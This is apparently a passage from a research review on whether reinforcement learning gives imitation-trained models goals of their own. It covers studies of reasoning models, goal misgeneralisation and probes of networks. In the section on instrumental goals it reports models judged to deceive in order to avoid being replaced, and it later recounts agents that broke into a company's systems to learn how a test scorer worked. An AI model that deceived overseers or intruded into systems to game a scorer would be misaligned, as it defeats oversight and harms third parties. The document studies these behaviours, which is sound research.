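Suppose that 5% of an imitator's attempts at a task include a retry, and that these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. In 1,000 attempts, 50 include a retry and 30 of those succeed. Of the other 950, 190 succeed. If engineers keep only the 220 successes and train the imitator to copy them, about 14% of its next attempts will include a retry. If $q_k$ is the share after $k$ rounds, then

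$$\frac{q_{k+1}}{1-q_{k+1}} = \frac{0.6}{0.2}\cdot\frac{q_k}{1-q_k},$$

so the odds of a retry triple in every round.

| Rounds of training on successes | Attempts that include a retry | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 59% | 43% |
| 4 | 81% | 52% |

By the fourth round of this calculation, the imitator retries about sixteen times as often as when it only copied people. Nothing in the calculation represents the outcome or the purpose of retrying. Humming would spread at the same rate if attempts in which a robot hummed happened to succeed three times as often as silent ones. Selection alone can therefore make an imitator much more persistent than its demonstrators.

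Selection can also favour habits that produce much the same behaviour as a goal would. Suppose the key is useless in some training tasks, a note marks it as useless, and the robot loses points for time spent on it. Attempts that begin with reading the note will score better and become more common, and the robot will learn to leave useless keys alone. The two hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly for changes that never occurred in training.

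### Habits that came before the reward

If outcome training mainly selects among a model's existing habits, its results should depend on which habits the model starts with. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

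The researchers had another language model count four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to imitate solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen combinations of these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama models that had copied backtracking improved about as much as Qwen. Llama models that had copied blank reasoning, or filler as long as the real solutions, stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help.

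Copying wrong solutions worked as well as copying right ones, as long as the solutions showed the habits. Li and colleagues had already shown that models can learn from corrupted reasoning. In this experiment, reinforcement learning then made the copied habits effective, even though the solutions they came from were wrong.

In models that started with all four habits, reinforcement learning also made backtracking and checking more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. But each of the two declining habits survived in models that had copied only that habit and backtracking. The habits seem to compete, with each one's survival depending on which others the model has.

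The experiment covers two small models and one game, although a version with broader material gave a similar result. After Llama trained on mathematical web pages that the researchers had selected for the four habits and rewritten, it later improved about as much as Qwen. Pages with few of the habits helped little. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. The search could have continued without the comments because Qwen had a goal of reaching the target, or because training selected the shorter form, if that form succeeded at least as often.

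*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines how a base model, which has had only pretraining, differs from a version of it trained to reason at length. The researchers built a hybrid of the two in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's internal activity to pick one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as backtracking or checking. The researchers then push the base model towards that kind of step by adding a vector to its internal activity. If the reasoning model had mainly learned when to use skills that the base model already had, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model.

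For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three mathematics tests. On one test, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, although the vectors affected only about 12% of tokens. For four models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, the hybrid closed an average of 11% of the gap. In checks on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap when the kind of step was chosen at random, and random vectors made it worse than the base model.

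On this evidence, imitation added new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use old ones. The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the imitators learned. On the two harder tests, the hybrids of the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning closed only half to three fifths of the gap. The hybrid also uses the finished reasoning model throughout, so it doesn't show that the base model could have worked out when to use each way of reasoning by itself.

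Learning when to use old skills is also compatible with having a goal. Someone who wants a drawer open makes much the same movements as someone idly fiddling with it, but chooses each movement based on how the last one went. A classifier that identifies when to backtrack could be detecting either a learned cue or the effect of a goal.

### Many attempts from the untrained model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models can solve anything that their base models can't. Their training used verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks whether the final answer is correct. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

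$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 2% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

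In mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

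With that many attempts, a model may reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in one problem set. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one line of reasoning was sound. They also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, but they checked this on only two problems. A model trained to imitate a stronger one did solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that imitation can add something new.

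### Whether outcome training adds new means

Several groups have disputed the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Liu and colleagues argue in their ProRL work that longer training lets a model reach solutions outside its earlier range (cited in Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*). According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the ProRL gains came on tasks that the base model did badly, especially two-dimensional letter puzzles.

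*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a starker case, using a family of artificial programming puzzles with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model fully solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) similarly claims that models that work with images learned to solve spatial problems that the base models had failed no matter how many times they tried.

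A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem may still be able to do each step some of the time. Suppose a puzzle has five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the puzzle in about one attempt in 3,000, so it has only a 4% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the puzzle 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by improving steps that the model can already do sometimes.

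Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than any in training, and puzzles whose solutions had a different structure. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by chaining two questions became better at chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had learned two mathematical skills separately often failed to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a qualitatively new strategy.

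Yao and colleagues suggest that both camps may be right about different stages of training. In their simplified analysis, each possible token $v$ has a score $z_v$ that determines its probability $\pi(v)$. The expected change in the score after one training step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(v)$ measures how much better than average the attempts with that token score. Because $\pi(v)$ multiplies everything else, a token that the model rarely tries hardly changes at first, however good it is. Training initially favours whichever fairly good option is already common, which narrows the model's range. Once that option is close to certain, its score grows more slowly, and a rarer and better one can gain at its expense. By this rule, the retrying imitator would also start more slowly than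 in the table above, because at first it seldom retries.

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce solutions that the starting model would almost never have found, at least when training begins with steps it can sometimes do. But a new way of acting is poor evidence of a new goal. A robot might have the goal of getting a key and pursue it using only movements it copied. Another robot, rewarded for each step, might learn a five-step routine that no person ever showed it, and keep performing it after someone has taken the key away.

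### Instrumental goals during training

Another way to detect goals is to look for their side effects. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep running, gather resources and avoid interference. These are called instrumental goals because they serve other ends. In 2025, He et al. built a benchmark to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue such goals more than models trained on human feedback. But models from different developers differ in many ways besides their training method, so it is hard to attribute a gap between the two groups to reinforcement learning.

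Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by running the same benchmark on successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had released versions from each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In one of the benchmark's 76 tasks, the model manages a three-person project, a worker falls ill on the first day, and the model must report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model judges whether the response contains instrumental behaviour, such as deception to avoid being replaced.

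| Version of the model | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The smaller model's rate rose during training but ended below where it started. If reinforcement learning steadily built general goals, the rate should have kept rising. The rate also fell in a larger model of the same family, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final version. Part of the smaller model's rise came before reinforcement learning began, and a before-and-after comparison would have missed the rise entirely.

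Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to seek resources or protect itself, and may narrow its behaviour to what the checking program rewards. If so, the copied talk of self-preservation would fade through selection, because it never helped the model solve problems. But the model may equally have become less likely to write such thoughts down while still being able to have them.

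The measurements are also rough. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned longer, more of their responses may have ended before the model decided what to do. The prompts also assign the model a goal and often hint at a threat to it. A high score may therefore measure how readily a model continues a story about a threatened machine, a habit it could have copied from fiction.

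### Goals other than the rewarded one

Even if outcome training gives an imitator a goal, that goal may not be the one engineers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation and describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained player usually ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not distinguish them.

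Counting the coins collected would have hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar player and found that it still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline player. It may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Varying the training levels helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), players trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

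It is debatable whether the CoinRun player had a wrong goal. It avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles on its way right, which looks like pursuing a goal in varied ways, but a set of reactions such as "run right unless something is in the way" could produce the same behavior. These players also learned by reinforcement learning from the start, whereas an imitator begins with habits from its demonstrators, which gives outcome training more existing habits to strengthen.

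Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier training affects the results of later training. They trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them on a different target. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

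The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

so that an object one point ahead would win about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new one less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up preferring.

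By analogy, an imitator could keep pursuing its demonstrators' goals even after outcome training starts rewarding something else. The analogy is loose, since both stages here were reinforcement learning and the agents were far simpler than a language model. A consistent ranking is also weaker evidence of goals than it sounds, because an agent that simply moves towards crosses more readily than towards rings would have one too.

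### What reward does to a system

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that people wrongly expect a trained system to want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the system need not represent reward for this to happen, just as the retrying imitator never represented success. Turner doesn't deny that training can produce goals. In the example with the keys, the robot might come to want keys, or want drawers to be open, without caring about the score.

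One reply is that the argument depends on the kind of system. Some programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, choose moves by predicting the reward that would follow, so they do aim at predicted reward. Another reply is that if a system has learned how engineers score it, and attempts that cater to the scorer succeed more often than attempts that just do the task well, training will strengthen whatever computations take the scorer into account. Turner's account allows for this, because Turner claims only that training on reward doesn't automatically produce a goal of getting reward. How often such a goal forms is an empirical question.

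Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has argued in several essays that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, since a language model predicts what a person would write and then writes it. A child who copies an older sister, by contrast, usually does so because she wants to be like her, so her imitation serves a motive of her own. Byrnes infers that the human-like behaviour of language models owes much to imitation, and that we shouldn't expect it from systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning. Such a system would pursue whatever its reward function had trained it to value.

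Results from Gandhi, Yue, Venhoff and their colleagues suggest, in reply to Byrnes, that outcome training of language models has mostly relied on skills the models had already copied, and so may preserve much of the copied conduct. This argument weakens as longer training takes models further from their starting point, which researchers replying to Yue and colleagues say it can. It also assumes that copied conduct is harmless, but a model that has copied people's skills may also have copied how they pursue their goals.

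Turner and Byrnes disagree less than it might seem from their essays. Byrnes mostly discusses systems that plan with a learned estimate of value, where reward shapes what the system seeks fairly directly. Turner mainly argues against the assumption that any policy trained on reward must seek reward. Neither view settles whether later outcome training gives an imitator a goal or only stronger habits, or what the goal would be.

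### Agents in use

The agents people used in 2026 had usually been through both imitation and outcome training, and developers seldom disclose the proportions. When an agent meets an error and succeeds by trying another route, its success doesn't show whether it is copying programmers who did the same, repeating a habit that training selected, or pursuing a goal.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test the month before. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the test's scorer worked. An agent that had acquired the goal of scoring well might investigate the scorer. But selection could also produce this behaviour if past attempts that looked into the scorer tended to score higher. Programmers also often read a test to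 find out why their program fails it, so the agents' first steps could have come from imitation.

An agent's own account of its aims isn't conclusive evidence, because the agent may have copied that account too. Its stated goals also depend on what it has just been doing. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, had agents work towards one goal and then switch to another. The longer the first phase lasted, the further the agents drifted from the goal they were supposed to pursue, and their stated goals drifted with their actions. When the study switched the goal without adding other pressure, agents that had drifted mostly stated a mixture of the two goals. An agent in use that keeps pursuing an abandoned task may likewise be continuing its recent pattern of behaviour rather than acting on a lasting goal from training.

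Observing agents in use can show that their persistence extends to unfamiliar situations, or that it continues after an instruction to stop. Both findings matter to anyone who has to control the agent, whatever causes the persistence. To learn the cause, an outside observer would need to give the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after its outcome training.

### Devaluing the outcome before and after training

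No published experiment appears to have tested whether an imitator keeps pursuing an outcome that has been made worthless, then repeated the test on the same imitator after outcome training. Comparing the results would be the most direct test of the two hypotheses, and researchers could do this with open models whose developers release versions from before and after outcome training.

One design would use a simulated room in which an agent collects red and blue tokens from containers that often fail to open on the first try. Researchers would train an imitator on people doing this, then make two copies of it. One copy would get outcome training, earning a point for each token of either colour. The other would train for the same length of time on recordings of people's successful attempts, to control for extra practice and for seeing more successes. No token would lose its value during training.

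Before the test, the researchers send each system a message saying that red tokens no longer count, then ask it which tokens count to check that it has understood. They give no feedback during the test, so that the system can't learn from experience that red tokens earn nothing. They count how often it tries each container before giving up. The table gives invented figures for three cases.

| System | Attempts per red container | Attempts per blue container |
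|---|---|---|
| Imitator before outcome training | 4 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if training strengthened retrying in general | 10 | 20 |
| Afterwards, if training built a goal of collecting tokens that count | 1 | 20 |

The imitator already tries half as hard for red tokens as for blue ones, because it has copied people's loss of interest in worthless things. Selection could multiply its effort for both colours by the same amount, leaving the ratio at a half. It could also raise the ratio towards one, because a retry during training was as likely to be rewarded for a red token as for a blue one. Adams's rats showed a similar rise after long training. If outcome training gave the imitator a goal of its own, the ratio should instead fall, and fall further than in the copy that trained only on successful recordings.

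Passing this test wouldn't show that the system plans. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of work on learning in animals and machines, notes that early devaluation studies changed only the outcome's value. A system that stores the usual results of each action could pass by looking up the new value, without working out a route. The researchers should also change the route, for example by telling the agent that the blue tokens are now behind a door it has opened before only for other reasons. A system that plans towards the tokens should go through the door at once, whereas one that relies on stored predictions would first need to learn where the door now leads.

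The experiment could also separate what the user wants from what the scorer counts. In one condition, the user still wants red tokens but the scorer has stopped counting them. In another, the scorer counts them but the user has no use for them. An agent whose goal is to be useful would try hardest in the first condition, and an agent whose goal is reward would try hardest in the second. The CoinRun results suggest testing for a third possible goal, such as opening containers regardless of what they hold.

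*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal, and it tests agents' abilities before changing their surroundings. In the token experiment, researchers could ask each system, in a separate trial, to ignore the red containers. If a system can do this but keeps opening them after learning that red tokens are worthless, lack of ability does not explain its failure to adapt.

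The closest published proposal, in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), is about whether models have something like good and bad feelings. A language model would explore a maze containing "Gold" and "Mold" while experimenters adjusted its internal activity along a direction that may track how well things are going for it. If the model treats that signal as reward, it should learn to seek Gold and avoid Mold, then do the opposite after experimenters reverse the signal. This would test whether a model can learn what to seek from an internal signal within a single conversation. The experiment would not compare a model before and after outcome training, and the proposal includes no results.

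## Evidence from inside trained networks

Behavioural tests such as outcome devaluation let researchers infer a system's goal from how it acts when circumstances change. Researchers can also look for the goal in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as which drawer a recorded person wants to open. The network itself stays unchanged. If $x$ is the list of activations, a linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ the probability

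$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x}},$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights that training chooses for that answer. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't work out the fact by itself from raw information about the input.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network runs and watch what happens to its behaviour. One method reuses the probe's weights and replaces $x$ with

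$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_k,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This raises the probe's score for answer $k$. If the network uses the same activations to choose its actions, it should now act as if $k$ were true.

Decoding a goal from a network's activations is weaker evidence that the network uses the goal than changing its behaviour by altering that representation, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls interventions an important check for this reason. A probe can also detect something that accompanies the goal instead of the goal itself. If everyone who wants the drawer open, and no one else, puts on gloves first, a probe could identify the goal perfectly from a network that represents only the gloves.

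A successful intervention shows that behaviour depends on certain activations, but researchers need further tests to find out what those activations represent. For example, if a network predicts reaching from gloves, altering its representation of gloves will change how it reaches, just as altering a representation of a goal would in a network that used one.

### The players behind the moves

An early study of what imitators represent about their demonstrators used chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games people played online. Each game was a string of characters that listed the moves but not the players' ratings, and the models learned to predict the next character.

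A probe on the larger model could nevertheless distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Only the difference between the two figures is evidence that the model had learned to estimate skill.

Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and used the result as a "skill vector". The table shows how often the larger model beat Stockfish, a chess engine, at its weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win.

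| Start of the game | Model unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the vector hardly helped in normal games but multiplied the win rate by 2.6 in games that opened with random moves. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts more of it. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Much of the unaltered model's poor play in these games therefore came from its estimate of the players' skill. The self-delusion argument implies that the model's own blunders could also lead it to play like a weak player, though Karvonen didn't test this.

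The models had only 25 and 50 million parameters. Strong and weak players also reach different kinds of position, so the skill vector may reflect those differences as well as skill. Later work on other chess imitators has examined the same question with better controls. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and receives the players' ratings as an input, so they could keep the position fixed and change only the rating. They chose positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

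Jiao and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2 for 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a piece. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical feature it varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. This suggests that when Maia-2 blunders at low ratings, it still represents what makes the move a mistake. Part of the stability across ratings follows from Maia-2's design, because its first layers process the board before the rating has any influence.

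The researchers also retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into moves, to choose the best move. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it to the lower ones. The activations that produced the blunders must therefore have contained most of the information the last layer needs to find the best move.

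However, they trained a separate last layer for each feature, using only positions where that feature mattered. Such a layer is a little like a hint to look for a fork, and it usually did worse than the original on other kinds of position. Strengthening the activations associated with the relevant feature, without retraining any layer, gave a smaller improvement, to 42.7%, while strengthening random activations gave 16.3%.

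Maia-2 is a real example of the imitator that could work out a better grip but fumbles as its clumsy demonstrator would. If it had adopted the players' goal of winning, it should have used the information in its activations to win. Instead, it used that information as a player of the stated rating would, which is what its training rewarded. Outcome training could make a network like this a much stronger player by changing only how it uses its existing representations, much as Venhoff and colleagues found for reasoning models.

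Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked at where such a network does its work. He used Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, and removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn (a head is a component that moves information between parts of the input). For each removal he measured the change in the network's score for a given move. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one by one, the average depth of the computation is

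$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer, out of eight layers. Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer, even though they became less likely, so the shift doesn't simply track the network's confidence in a move. The shift also doesn't seem to measure how far ahead the network looks, because it was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

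When researchers compare a network before and after outcome training, an intervention at one layer may stop working because the computation has moved, even if the network still represents the same thing.

### Setting an imitator's destination

The players in these recordings all had the same goal, winning, whatever their skill. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) used demonstrators with different goals. These were simulated agents that visited coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. Some moved around a grid, and others controlled the joints of a four-legged robot. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or goal labels. The researchers trained sequence models on them to predict the next action and, as a side task, the next observation.

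In the grid version, a probe could identify the location the demonstrator was heading for. The probability it assigned to the correct location rose as the recording went on, as expected if the imitator infers a goal from behaviour. The probe worked from the middle layers through the last.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a small "controller" for each destination $g$, which changes the activations $e$ at one layer to

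$$e' = e + U_g\, e,$$

where $U_g$ is a table of numbers. By switching controllers on in the right order, they could send the network through longer sequences of destinations than any in its training, in new orders, with a high success rate. This worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could read the destination in later layers too. A layer where researchers can read a goal is therefore not always a good place to change it.

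The controllers may have added some skill, because they were trained separately on recordings with labelled destinations and somewhat better demonstrators. But each controller is a fixed operation that gets information about the walls only from the network's activations, so most of the ability to get around obstacles must have come from the imitator.

An imitator trained without reward can thus contain a state that directs varied movements towards an end, including combinations that no demonstrator showed. This nearly meets the definition of a built goal used in the debate over outcome training, except that the researchers chose the destinations. If they had not, the imitator would presumably have guessed from the history which destination the demonstrator wanted, and used that.

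Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a second network to find useful controllers without labels, then used reinforcement learning to choose among them. The combined system learned tasks with rare rewards, on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed when applied to the imitator. Reinforcement learning was choosing among goals that the network had already learned to represent through imitation. Training on outcomes might do something similar in other systems. But the researchers had to add extra components to achieve this, and the failure of the ordinary method suggests that it doesn't happen easily.

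### Altering a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned to play Sokoban entirely from reward. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make a level unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner. They investigated whether the network had learned to plan even though its design has no separate component for predicting how a move will change the board.

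The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both kinds did much better than probes that received only the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few moves of a level, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed if the initial route was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate.

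To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added its vector for the direction that follows the long route to the activations at the start of that route. An intervention counted as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

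| Layer altered | Player takes the long way | With random vectors | Box takes the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size also worked fairly often, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network. The probes' vectors worked much more often, and in the researchers' examples, the decoded route changed along with the behaviour. The routes also became readable at about the stage of training when the network began to solve more levels if given time to wait. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes as well as forming them consists mainly of individual examples.

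This network meets William James's test fairly well, since it reached the same end by another path when the researchers blocked the first one in its activations. But they did not try to change the goal itself, which would have meant making the network push boxes somewhere other than the targets. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second network design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks trained by reward plan in general.

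### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained with imitation and reinforcement learning. The model received a text map of a grid, 7 to 15 squares on each side, and had to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible. It chose worse moves when the grid was larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating the map, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference, so its choices didn't depend on a familiar layout.

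The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few non-optimal moves, but 75% of them went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without. With about a hundred pairs of runs, chance could explain that gap.

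The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the detours are a habit copied from people for whom keys were useful. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before opening a door. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the attraction to keys.

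The researchers probed the model's activations from just before it began to reason. A linear probe identified the contents of squares with only 39.1% accuracy on 11-by-11 grids, while a more flexible probe reached 75.7%. The more flexible probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% to 60%.

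These probes recovered the marked square's position, but this does not show that they recovered a goal, because the position was in the prompt and a model asked only to describe the map would presumably represent it too. The researchers also tested whether the decoded maps explained the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. But most moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one, and the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall. The decoded map therefore looks more like an imprecise copy of the real grid than a better account of what guided the model.

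Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line, but the activations do seem to contain a rough plan.

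The interventions gave much weaker support. The researchers replaced activations from one run with those from another in which the goal or the starting point was in a different place, so that a different move was correct. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, but doing this for the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model the other grid. The information may be spread over many layers, or the probes may have read a copy that the model didn't use.

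### What separates the two kinds of training

The table compares the networks by what researchers could read from them and what happened when they changed it.

| Network | How it learned | What probes recovered | Effect of changing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's chess model | Copying human games | The players' skill | Stronger or weaker play |
| Maia-2 | Copying human games at a given rating | Features of the position | More best moves at low ratings |
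| Kobayashi and colleagues' models | Copying agents with unlabelled goals | The current destination | Travel to a chosen destination |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Imitation and reinforcement learning | Rough positions and some upcoming moves | None when changing one layer |
| Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network | Reward alone | Planned routes | A different route to the same end |

The Sokoban result does not show that outcome training creates goals that imitation does not, because an imitator also changed course when researchers altered the destination it represented. In an imitator, such a state may be the demonstrator's goal, inferred to predict the next action, and neither method shows whose goal it is. The networks also differ in size, design and task, and the researchers looked for different things in each. GPT-OSS-20B's resistance to single-layer changes may be due more to its size than to its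 training.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues that found signs of learned look-ahead in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that improves by playing against itself. Leela's network learns to predict game results and the moves chosen by a search program that uses the network. It therefore learns partly by imitating a stronger version of itself, so its look-ahead could come from copying a planner.

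No published study appears to have trained one architecture on the same task by imitation and by outcome, then compared the resulting networks internally. *Chessformer* comes closest. Monroe and colleagues used one basic design for Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves, and for a Leela network that solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles without searching ahead. But they trained both by supervised learning, Maia-3 on human games and the Leela network on recorded games of Leela against itself. The Leela network was also more than twice as large, and the paper does not compare how the two networks represent plans.

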